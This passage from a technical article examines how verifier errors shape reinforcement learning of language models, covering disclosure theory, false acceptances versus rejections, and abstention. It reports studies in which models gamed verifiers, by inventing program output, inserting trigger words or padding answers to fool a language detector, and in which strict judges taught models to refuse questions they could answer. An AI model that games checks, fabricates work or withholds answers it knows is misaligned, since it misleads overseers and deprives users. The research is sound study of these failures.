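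The total error is (2z − 1)²/2 + (1 − z)². Its slope is 6z − 4, which is zero at z = 2/3. There, each of the three triangles has an area of 1/18, so the total error is 1/6.

| Lowest record that gets the job | False rejections | False acceptances | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 2/3 | 5.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| 3/4 | 12.5% | 6.3% | 18.8% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The best cut is stricter than the 0.5 that seems natural, because the worker will always show the better record. But it is much more lenient than the worst-case assumption of the disclosure argument, under which the employer would hire nobody. These totals count both errors equally. If a false acceptance is c times as bad as a false rejection, the best cut of this kind is (1 + c)/(2 + c), or 3/4 when c is 2.

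Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that no other rule, even one that involves chance, has a lower total error. Suppose there are three workers. The first has records of 0.6 and 0.6 and deserves the job. The second, with 0.6 and 0.3, and the third, with 0.3 and 0.6, don't. If the employer hires the first worker after checking job one, the second can tell the same story and pass the same check. If the employer checks job two instead, the third can. Any rule therefore makes at least one mistake, on average, among the three. Glazer and Rubinstein combine such groups of three without overlap and show that the unavoidable mistakes add up to 1/6.

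By the same argument, the best rule must allow both kinds of error. An employer who never hires an undeserving worker has to reject practically everyone and is wrong half the time, while one who never rejects a deserving worker is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

A seemingly arbitrary demand can also reduce errors. In Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, a speaker's case is good if at least three of five facts support it, but the speaker has time to present only two. If the listener accepts any two supporting facts, the error rate is 10/32, all of it false acceptances. If the listener insists on two neighboring facts, such as the second and third, the rate falls to 5/32. That includes one false rejection, which occurs when only the first, third and fifth facts support the speaker.

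Random checks help when a claim depends on how two facts fit together. In another example from the 2004 paper, a lawyer says that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can question only one. If the lawyer must first report both testimonies and the judge then picks a witness at random, a lawyer whose witnesses agree has to misreport one of them and gets caught half the time. With ten equally likely testimonies per witness, the judge errs in 5% of cases, compared with 9% under the best rule that doesn't use randomness. A verifier that can check only a few steps of a long answer could likewise pick them at random after the generator has written it.

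### Are people skeptical enough?

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested the disclosure argument in a laboratory with almost the same five-level game. In each round, a computer drew a number from 1 to 5, and the sender could report it or stay silent but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. The 324 participants played 45 rounds in changing pairs.

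There were three versions. In one, participants kept the same role throughout, and in another, they switched roles at random. In both, they learned nothing about the results of each round. In the third, roles also switched, and both players learned the true number and the guess after each round.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
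| Senders who reported a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| True average after silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |

Disclosure unraveled from the top but stopped at around level 2. Without feedback, this made sense for the senders, since receivers guessed about 2.25 on average when a sender hid a 2. When the researchers later asked senders what receivers had guessed, their estimates were accurate on average.

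The receivers were too trusting, though not naive enough to assume the overall average of 3. Confusion or generosity probably caused some of their error, since they also guessed slightly too high when a sender reported a 1. But Jin and colleagues estimated these effects from the rounds with reported numbers and found that the effects explained little of the error after silence.

Feedback almost completely corrected the receivers' guesses. In the last 15 rounds with feedback, their guesses averaged 1.50, and the true average was 1.46. Without feedback, guesses were still about 0.4 to 0.6 too high. Receivers playing for ten times the money still lost about the same share of their possible earnings, and showing participants how often senders had reported each number did not significantly change their guesses.

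The participants were people, so the numbers are weak evidence about AI judges. But a judge with fixed weights is like a receiver without feedback, since it gets no information about which of its verdicts were wrong.

### What carries over to a trained model

The reward can teach a generator to respond to a skeptical default even if the generator never reasons about equilibrium. Suppose it writes eight right answers to a question, and only two include a derivation that the verifier can check. Under a skeptical default, only those two pass. The advantage formula gives them +1.73 and the other six −0.58, so derivations become more common. Under a permissive default, all eight pass and get an advantage of zero, so the generator doesn't learn to show its work.

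This only works if the generator sometimes produces proof by chance. If none of the eight answers includes a derivation, a verifier with a skeptical default rejects them all, and the generator learns nothing then either. A human seller would work out what the buyer wanted to see, but the generator can't work that out from the score.

A verifier can also remove the incentive by ignoring proof. Milgrom noted that his game has a second possible outcome, in which the buyer disregards every report and the salesman says nothing useful. He set it aside because a sensible buyer wouldn't ignore good evidence, but a verifier that compares only the final answer with a reference does ignore it.

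How far the other conditions hold depends on the task:

- **The sender has the evidence.** A generator can often write out a derivation or a program. It may have nothing to show for a fact it simply remembers, such as the capital of the Roman Republic. It also may not know whether its answer is right, whereas the seller in the theory knows the quality exactly.
- **Proof is cheap.** Writing more costs little in most training runs until the answer reaches the length limit.
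- **The reader knows what the sender could have shown.** A developer can specify the expected proof for a math problem. For an essay or a piece of advice, it is often unclear what a complete case would look like.
- **False proof is impossible.** This holds fairly well when a program checks the whole proof, as proof checkers do in formal mathematics. Test suites come close if they are thorough. It fails for a judge that reads prose, because a language model can invent sources, steps and reports of checks it never made.

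A generator that cannot prove a right answer may learn to abstain. Quality is fixed in the disclosure game but can change in training, so a skeptical default could make a generator better at the task as well as more open about its work. Training usually changes only the generator, though some setups, such as prover-verifier games, train the verifier too.

Fabrication is the biggest problem for the prediction. Suppose two of the eight answers are right and include a real derivation, two are wrong but include a fake derivation that fools the judge, and four are right but include no derivation. A skeptical judge accepts the first four and rejects the rest. Each accepted answer gets an advantage of +1 and each rejected answer gets −1, so training makes the two wrong answers more likely and the four right answers without derivations less likely.

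## Which mistake harms training more, rejecting good work or accepting bad work?

Accepting bad work usually does more harm, because a generator can learn to produce more of whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. Rejecting good work mostly slows training. When errors are random, so that the generator cannot influence them, neither mistake is clearly worse.

### Random errors weaken the signal

With random errors, the chances a and b that a right and a wrong answer pass don't depend on anything else in the answer. As before, the average score is aθ + b(1 − θ), where θ is the generator's accuracy. On average, an answer's score differs from this by:

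- right answer: a − [aθ + b(1 − θ)] = (1 − θ)(a − b)
- wrong answer: b − [aθ + b(1 − θ)] = −θ(a − b)

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 when it accepts an answer and 0 when it rejects one. It accepts correct answers with probability a and incorrect answers with probability b, and a fraction θ of the generator's answers are correct. The training procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. With a perfect verifier, a is 1 and b is 0, so the expected difference is 1 − θ for correct answers and −θ for incorrect ones. An imperfect verifier multiplies both differences by a − b, which is Youden's J. Leniency that raises a and b equally therefore doesn't change either difference.

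The procedure then divides by the standard deviation of the scores. If q is the share of answers that the verifier accepts, the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is

J / √(q(1 − q))

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived this formula for very large groups and used it to predict the course of training:

- **J above zero:** Wrong answers become rarer and eventually disappear. A lower J only makes this slower, so at J = 0.5 training takes roughly twice as many steps.
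- **J at zero:** The verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and training has no direction.
- **J below zero:** The verifier prefers wrong answers, and training makes the generator worse.

The prediction assumes that the generator is sometimes right, since training can't reinforce an answer that never appears. It also assumes no KL penalty, a common addition to the reward that discourages the generator from moving far from its starting point. With the penalty, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, so a lower J reduces final accuracy as well as slowing learning.

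Rad and colleagues tested this on Python programming with Qwen2.5-3B, which solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. They flipped the verdicts of a test suite at random and trained for 1,410 steps, five times per setting:

| J | False acceptances | False rejections | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
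| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results change direction around J = 0, as predicted. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy verifiers would eventually have matched the perfect one.

At J = 0.3, false acceptances harmed training more than false rejections did. Rad and colleagues conclude that false acceptances are especially dangerous, but the difference is only 1.4 points, or about eight of the 594 validation problems. They link this result to their prediction for late training, which instead implies that false rejections do more harm, because the share of wrong answers after t steps shrinks like 1/t² if there are no false rejections and only like 1/t if there are some.

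The gap formula explains the result better, because the model was still wrong most of the time. On a question it gets right 13% of the time, the gap is 1.55 with only false rejections and 0.68 with only false acceptances. With the experiment's groups of eight answers, the ratio between the two gaps shrinks to about 1.25 to 1, because many groups contain no accepted answer.

By the same formula, the strict judge gives the larger gap when the generator is right less than half the time, and the lenient judge does when it is right more than half the time. The lenient and strict judges compared earlier both had a J of 0.6. For a generator with 10% accuracy, the gap is 1.25 under the lenient judge and 1.64 under the strict one. At 90% accuracy, it is 1.64 under the lenient judge and 1.25 under the strict one.

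In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude the opposite, that false rejections hurt more. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of simple math problems, using 36 combinations of random error rates and one run per setting. The equations they fitted to the final scores give their conclusion little support. For the larger model, fitted accuracy peaks at 30% false acceptances and no false rejections, about 8.5 points higher than with a perfect verifier. With 27% false rejections and no false acceptances, it is still about 8 points higher than with a perfect verifier.

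For the smaller model, false rejections even do less harm than false acceptances, according to the equation. The model loses about 10 points when the false rejection rate is 50%, compared with 14 when the false acceptance rate is 50%. The smaller model was also right less often, so the difference between the models is in the direction the gap formula predicts.

Two verifiers with the same J can produce different results if their errors are correlated differently. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on basic Python problems and inverted the test results for randomly chosen groups of answers. Inverting a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so if this happens with probability p, the average signal is multiplied by 1 − 2p, which is J when both error rates are p. With 20% of groups inverted, scores late in training stayed within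 one point of the 89.0% that the model reached with correct tests, although the confidence interval allows a loss of almost three points. Inverting the results of individual answers did more damage even at a rate of 10%, lowering the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%.

According to this paper, its test of unequal error rates cannot rank the two mistakes. The errors applied to whole groups, so swapping the two rates left the distribution of advantages unchanged for ordinary answers. Gupta and Joshi nevertheless cite the paper as advising developers to avoid false acceptances first.

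### Errors that a generator can learn

Many verifier errors are systematic. For example, a rule that can't read a certain format rejects every right answer written in it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared such errors with random ones in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They chose a task that a program can check exactly, adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers (such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756), and planted errors in the otherwise perfect verifier.

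The generators were Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. Both solved roughly 20% of the problems at first and about 90% after 500 training steps with the perfect verifier. Each step used 64 questions with four answers each. The planted errors led to three outcomes:

- **Delay:** Accuracy rises more slowly but ends near the level reached with a perfect verifier.
- **Plateau:** Accuracy rises and then stops well below that level.
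- **Collapse:** Accuracy falls during training, often to almost nothing.

On 500 new problems, the trained models had the following accuracy:

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Typical outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | delay |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common math format | 85.2% | 93.0% | delay |
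| Rejects right answers that don't use it | 85.1% | 84.6% | delay |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

The random errors again produced no consistent ranking. False rejections hurt OLMo more, while false acceptances hurt Qwen more. But among the systematic errors, every type of false acceptance in the table did more damage than either type of false rejection. The pattern held in repeated runs, with two other training algorithms, and with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

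The two keywords had different effects because the models learned different habits along with them. Models that learned to use "Certainly" put it at the start of an answer and mostly did the arithmetic correctly, while models that learned to use "python" wrote a program, did not run it, and made up its output.

Egashira and colleagues then tried about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, with a separate training run of OLMo for each. They measured how often each phrase appeared before training and its "conditional advantage", the average advantage that answers containing it would get from a perfect verifier. A positive value means that answers with the phrase tend to be better than others. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

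| Rewarded phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that were associated with good answers spread and led to a plateau. Phrases associated with bad answers caused a collapse if they were common at the start, but otherwise tended to disappear before they did any harm. When the phrase was "reason step by", which comes from the prompt, the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering.

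A verifier's initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how accurate the trained model will be. In another test, the verifier accepted approximate answers only if they erred in one direction, for instance by being too high. At first it accepted fewer wrong answers than a verifier that allowed errors in both directions, but the models trained with it were less accurate, especially OLMo.

In the experiment's most extreme case of false rejection, the verifier rejected every right answer in English, so at the start it rejected nearly all right answers. Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, and its accuracy then rose much as it had with the other false rejections, but later. OLMo instead learned to add repetitive English words, which made the language detector misclassify its answers.

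### Why the two mistakes teach different things

A generator can learn to avoid a systematic false rejection and still learn the task, because the verifier rewards only right answers. Suppose four of eight answers to an arithmetic problem are right, three in English and one in Chinese, and the verifier rejects every answer in English. The right Chinese answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. Training makes Chinese more common, but wrong answers in Chinese still fail, so the generator must also get the arithmetic right. Once the generator rarely uses English, the verifier makes few errors.

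If a verifier systematically accepts wrong answers that contain some trigger, the generator can earn reward without being right. Group-relative training reinforces these answers like any other accepted answers, unless the developer has it ignore accepted answers altogether. If answers with the trigger become more common, the verifier makes more errors, until it accepts everything. Every answer then gets the same reward, so all advantages are zero and the generator stops learning, whatever its accuracy. If the habit that comes with the trigger also makes the answers worse, accuracy falls before learning stops.

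The two mistakes also affect what a developer can conclude from a rising reward. If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer, a reward of 80% (the share of answers it accepts) means that at least 80% of the answers are right. If it never rejects a right answer, the same reward means that at most 80% are right.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyzed a verifier that never rejects right answers and derived when reward rises while accuracy falls. This happens when the verifier accepts more answers, but the share of them that are wrong grows enough to outweigh that gain. For example, if acceptance rises from 50% to 70% while the wrong share of accepted answers grows from 20% to 50%, accuracy falls from 40% to 35%. Moya and colleagues also proved that a developer cannot detect this from the training record alone, however detailed it is, because accepted wrong answers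 look the same in it as accepted right ones. The developer needs to check some accepted answers separately.

Gupta and Joshi report that generators have also learned to exploit real AI judges during training, in some cases until the generators' true performance collapsed. Plesner and colleagues replaced their test suite with judges that predicted whether code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the generator's best score was 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its best score was 70.4%, and the score later declined while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong results for each correct one it accepted. Each judge was used in only one run, and the judges differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that false acceptances caused the decline.

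Not every systematic false acceptance is dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete tests accepted incorrect Python programs, which raised the training reward by 8.4 points, while accuracy on separate problems changed by only 0.2. The generator had not learned to write more programs that exploited the gaps in the tests. In the ETH experiment, rewarding the word "python" didn't harm an instruction-tuned Qwen model, because the model never used the word during training. The base models didn't learn to exploit the word either when the verifier rewarded it only half the time.

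### What false rejections cost

False rejections are common in practice. *TinyV* found that 38.5% of the answers a rule-based checker rejected in a math dataset were right. These errors were spread over many questions: the checker had rejected at least one right answer for 42.1% of the questions with a rejected answer. The most common cause was ordinary language, followed by formatting, such as a missing space, and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

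During training, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of all answers. Early on, it found no right answer for 50% of the questions, when the generator had actually failed on only 35%. The generator could therefore learn nothing from 15% of the questions, though it had solved each of them at least once. These tended to be questions it seldom got right, from which it had the most to learn.

*TinyV*'s remedy is a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that rechecks only the answers the rule has rejected. This adds about 6% to the cost of training. The table compares the results with those of the rule alone:

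| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rule → recheck | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rule → recheck |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% → 68.7% | 62.7% → 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% → 73.4% | 79.8% → 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% → 43.4% | 48.2% → 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% → 32.4% | 38.0% → 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% → 54.5% | 57.2% → 60.0% |

Most of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, which *TinyV* introduces as a set of questions whose answers are hard to check. Without it, the average gain is only 0.2 points for the general model and 1.6 for the math model. So false rejections lowered the final score mainly on the kind of question that the rule could not grade.

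Rechecking only the rejections saves computation, but it can also introduce false acceptances. Suppose the rule accepts 80% of right answers and no wrong ones, and the second model rechecks the rest, accepting 90% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Together they accept 98% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, which raises J from 0.80 to 0.93. But every false acceptance comes from a language model, whose errors the generator may learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi point out that *TinyV* does not report how often its model accepts wrong answers.

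A generator can get around a false rejection only if the verifier still accepts the right answer in some other form. If the verifier rejects every answer in a domain, all scores there are 0 and the generator gets no signal. Egashira and colleagues note that performance in that domain can then at best plateau. Verifiers commonly reject some of the right answers in a domain. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept about 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science.

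### Limits of the case for rejection

A delay is harmless only if training continues long enough. With the larger OLMo model, Egashira and colleagues could run only 250 steps instead of 500, and the delayed runs ended further behind. Gupta and Joshi describe another study with a fixed budget and a KL penalty, in which random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. An unusual training setup may explain part of the drop, since restoring a standard limit on update size recovered about six points in a short test.

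More computation can make up for some of the damage. In Mitsuhashi and colleagues' study, the larger model did better with 64 answers per question and a verifier that made 30% errors of each kind than with four answers and a perfect verifier. But that required 16 times as many answers, and when the number of answers was equal, the model usually did worse with the noisy verifier.

False rejections do more harm on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that worked without reference answers and rejected 49.0% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but 0.6% in the easiest quarter. If a generator solves a problem 5% of the time, there is a 34% chance that a group of eight answers includes at least one right answer. If the verifier rejects half of the right answers, the chance that at least one earns a reward drops to 18%.

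False acceptances are also a problem on questions the generator rarely gets right. If the generator is right 5% of the time, a verifier that accepts all right answers and 10% of wrong ones rewards almost two wrong answers for every right one. If the verifier's errors are random, training still favors right answers, because a right answer is more likely to be accepted than a wrong one (J = 0.9). But if the accepted wrong answers share a feature, training can reinforce that feature instead.

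The two mistakes also occur together when the answer key is wrong, because the verifier then rejects the right answer and accepts a particular wrong one. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested this by replacing reference answers with the generator's own wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi reported drops of 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and 9.8 points when all were wrong. They also reported that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong references were actually right, so studies that don't check their labels can overestimate how much error training tolerates.

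How much error a generator tolerates in training also depends on the model and the subject. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced reference answers with the generator's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on math and science with up to 70% of references wrong. Llama got worse results on the same subjects once 50% were wrong, as did Qwen on graph problems. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cover, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a math benchmark with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, close to the 75.9% it reached without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

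Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 used a Qwen model. Most were about mathematics, and few trained models with more than 32 billion parameters. Some of Qwen's apparent tolerance of incorrect rewards may come from memory, since a model that has memorized the answers may need little help from its verifier. Wu, Zhang and colleagues note that gains from random or incorrect rewards appear mostly in Qwen2.5 models on well-known math benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi report that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each problem in one of these benchmarks, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

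The ETH experiment avoids this problem by generating new sums, but it covers only one simple task, in which every question has an exact answer. Abstaining also earned no reward, so the models could not respond to false rejections by declining to answer.

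## What does a strict judge teach a model to stop answering?

A strict judge can teach a model to stop answering whole kinds of question that it could answer correctly. This happens when "I don't know" earns some reward and the judge rejects most correct answers to one kind of question. The model can still produce those answers, but its accuracy and abstention rate may not show that it is withholding them.

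### When answering pays

As before, let a and b be the shares of right and wrong answers that the verifier accepts. An accepted answer earns 1, a rejected one earns 0, and "I don't know" earns c. If the generator's answer has a probability p of being right, it earns pa + (1 − p)b on average. Answering therefore pays when

b + p(a − b) > c

As long as the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, this is the same as p > (c − b) / (a − b). With c = 0.5, the result depends heavily on the verifier:

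| Verifier | Right answers accepted (a) | Wrong answers accepted (b) | Youden's J | Answering pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0.50 |
| Moderately strict | 75% | 10% | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Lenient | 95% | 60% | 0.35 | 0 (always pays) |
| Strict | 40% | 2% | 0.38 | 1 (never pays) |

The lenient and strict judges distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones about equally well, but a model trained with the lenient judge learns to always answer, while one trained with the strict judge learns to always abstain.

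### The experiment

Yue and Vance trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with this kind of reward, which gave 0.5 for "I don't know". Each run used 750 short factual questions from one of three datasets and usually lasted 120 steps, with eight answers per question. They then tested the models on about 750 new questions. They did 814 runs, varying mainly the verifier.

Some runs used an answer key and others used a judge. Five of the judges had 8 to 13 billion parameters and saw no reference answers. Yue and Vance used four cutoffs for the judges. One was the default of 0.5, and two were stricter cutoffs at which a judge accepted 50% or 35% of the answers the model gave before training. At the fourth, "key-matched" cutoff, the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did.

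The table shows how Llama did on new questions from PopQA, one of the datasets, after training with the Qwen3.5-9B judge or the answer key. The second column applies the inequality to the judge's measured error rates, a calculation Yue and Vance do not make.

| Verifier in training | Answering pays if p is above | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
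| Answer key | about 0.5 | 79% | 11% | 10% | 2% |
| Judge, default cut | 0.03 | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0% |
| Judge, key-matched cut | 0.57 | 68% | 6% | 26% | 42% |
| Judge, 50% cut | 0.85 | 50% | 2% | 48% | 88% |
| Judge, 35% cut | never pays | 38% | under 1% | 61% | 98% |

Llama never learned to abstain with the lenient default cutoff. With the strictest cutoff, it gave almost no wrong answers but withheld so many right ones that training lowered its average reward, based on the true correctness of its answers, from 80.7 to 69.0 out of 100.

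Based on the judge's average error rates, Llama should have stopped answering altogether at the 35% cut, but it still answered 39% of the questions. The averages combine kinds of question with very different error rates, as the last column partly shows.

### Capitals of former states

Yue and Vance wrote a test that asked for the capitals of 270 former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire, and 65 present-day ones. None of these questions appeared in training. Before training, Llama could name 187 of the former states' capitals and all 65 of the present-day ones. After training with any of four judges at the 35% cut, it refused to name 89% to 98% of the former states' capitals it had known, but only 1% to 6% of the present-day ones. For Qwen, the corresponding ranges were 53% to 82% and 3% to 5%.

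Llama learned this from very few examples. Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state, and Llama already answered 12 of them correctly. The Qwen judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers.

To test whether these verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list that copied another judge's rejections. They then changed only the verdicts on the 12 answers:

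| Right answers rejected, out of 12 | Former capitals Llama refused | Former capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The models' overall abstention rate stayed between 62% and 71% in all of these runs. The contrast was even sharper with a more lenient list, copied at the key-matched cut. Llama refused 5% of the questions about former capitals when the list accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them. It abstained on 8% of ordinary new questions in the first case and 6% in the second, so a developer monitoring the abstention rate would have missed the difference.

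Strictness alone explains part of the loss. As a control, Yue and Vance used an answer key that rejected right answers at random, and compared models that abstained about equally often. At the abstention rates of the 35% cut, random rejections made Llama lose 50% of the former capitals and Qwen 19%. At Llama's key-matched cut, Llama lost only 4% to 5% under random rejections, compared with 42% under the Qwen judge and 38% under the Mistral judge. The losses under those two judges varied widely between runs, from 10% to 68% for the Qwen judge. Under the other two judges, Llama lost only 3% and 7% at that cut.

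The models could still name most of the capitals they had refused to give. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama answered correctly in 95% of those cases and Qwen in 90%.

By contrast, when a judge approved individual wrong answers, the models did not generalize from them to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. A model can recognize a question about a former state, but no comparable feature marks one judge's isolated mistakes. This fits the earlier finding that generators learn from systematic errors.

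### How well the inequality explains the refusals

The inequality can also be applied to each kind of question separately. This calculation is again not Yue and Vance's own, but it uses their measurements for Llama at the 35% cut:

| Judge | Right answers accepted, former → present-day | Answering pays if p is above, former → present-day | Capitals refused, former → present-day |
|---|---|---|---|
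| Qwen3.5 | 13% → 86% | never pays → 0.57 | 98% → 1% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 14% → 91% | never pays → 0.54 | 94% → 6% |
| Gemma-4 | 37% → 88% | never pays → 0.56 | 91% → 1% |
| OLMo-2 | 16% → 54% | never pays → 0.92 | 89% → 5% |

All four judges accepted fewer than half of the right answers about former states, so even a model that was certain of a capital would have earned more by abstaining. For present-day states, a sufficiently confident model would have earned more by answering. The Qwen model's figures follow the same pattern. The calculation assumes that the judges accepted wrong capitals as rarely as other wrong answers, 2% to 3% of the time.

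The inequality predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. When the fixed list accepted eight of the 12 training answers (67%), a confident model should have kept answering, but Llama refused 85% of the former capitals. At the key-matched cut, the Qwen judge accepted 70% of the right answers about former states, and the models it trained refused 42%. The OLMo judge accepted 56%, and its models refused 7%. Yue and Vance themselves tried a rule based on expected reward and found that it did not explain the differences between judges.

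One likely reason is that what a model learns from one kind of question affects how it handles others. The list with four rejections also rejected many right answers to other questions, which encouraged abstention in general. Even with none of the 12 rejected, Llama stopped giving 31% of the former capitals. The models also treated differences of degree more like a rule. At the 35% cut, Llama refused to give 62% to 95% of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

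### Other kinds of question

The models also stopped answering questions that were not about former states. Yue and Vance tested the trained models on 2,569 further questions from PopQA, including ones that asked which country a place is in. Of the country questions that Llama had answered correctly in at least 31 of 32 attempts before training, it refused 83% after training with the judges at the 35% cut, 42% after equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. The figures for Qwen were 52%, 27% and 4%. The models also stopped giving the capitals of many little-known places that still exist.

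On some other kinds of question, the strict judges led models to withhold fewer known answers than random rejections did. Llama refused 56% of the questions about people's occupations that it had reliably answered before training with the judges, compared with 95% after random rejections. Across all three datasets, models trained by the judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with random rejections, so the judges mainly changed which questions the models refused.

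These results come from short factual questions, fairly small models and training with a KL penalty. Both lost categories came from PopQA, and most comparisons use two to six runs. Yue and Vance also looked for the effect in open-ended requests, some harmless and some harmful. The judges' rejections of harmless answers did not concentrate on any category there, so the task could not test the effect, and Yue and Vance did not train any models on it.

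### Verifiers that kept the category

Using a panel of judges did not solve the problem. Yue and Vance had five judges vote and set the judges' thresholds so that the panel accepted 35% of answers. The panel rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the models refused to answer 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the questions about former capitals. The judges made too many of the same mistakes. When one judge rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

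The models kept answering all the questions about former capitals when the Qwen judge could see the reference answer, or when the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge. Both judges used their default cuts, but at the 35% cut, even the judge with the reference answer caused Llama to refuse almost three quarters of these questions.

The last verifier used no outside knowledge. Before training, Yue and Vance drew 32 answers to each training question from the model. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Averaged over two models and three datasets, training on this "own vote" scored within 0.2 points of training on the real answer key. The Qwen model refused to answer 9% of the questions about former capitals, and Llama refused 11%.

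The vote works about as well as the key because models carry little of a verifier's knowledge over to new questions. Yue and Vance estimate that this knowledge corrects about one answer per hundred. The models mostly learn to abstain where their own answers are inconsistent. The vote fails when a model is consistently wrong. For Qwen on TriviaQA, answers on which 20 to 25 samples agreed were right only 47% of the time, and the vote scored 3.4 points below the key. Choosing how many samples must agree therefore still requires some labeled questions.

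### Penalties for wrong answers

A developer can also encourage abstention by penalizing wrong answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models guess partly because the usual scoring rewards it. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers this way.

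They propose stating a confidence target t in the question and scoring a right answer 1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). Answering then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero exactly when p > t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper gives 2 for the 75% target, but its own formula yields 3.)

This is equivalent to the earlier reward, because multiplying all three scores by 1 − t and adding t gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for "I don't know". The target t therefore plays the role of c, and the verifier's errors shift it in the same way. With the lenient judge from the first table, a target of 75% would lead a model to answer whenever it is more than 43% sure, since (0.75 − 0.60) / 0.35 = 0.43. With either of the two stricter judges, answering would never have a higher expected score than "I don't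 know".

Training a model to follow such targets proved difficult. An earlier method put a random target in each prompt and applied the matching penalty, but the model behaved almost identically whatever the target was. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced this to the advantage formula. Suppose a group of eight responses contains four wrong answers and four abstentions. The wrong answers get an advantage of −1 and the abstentions +1 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. The size affects the advantages only if a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and few groups contained all three.

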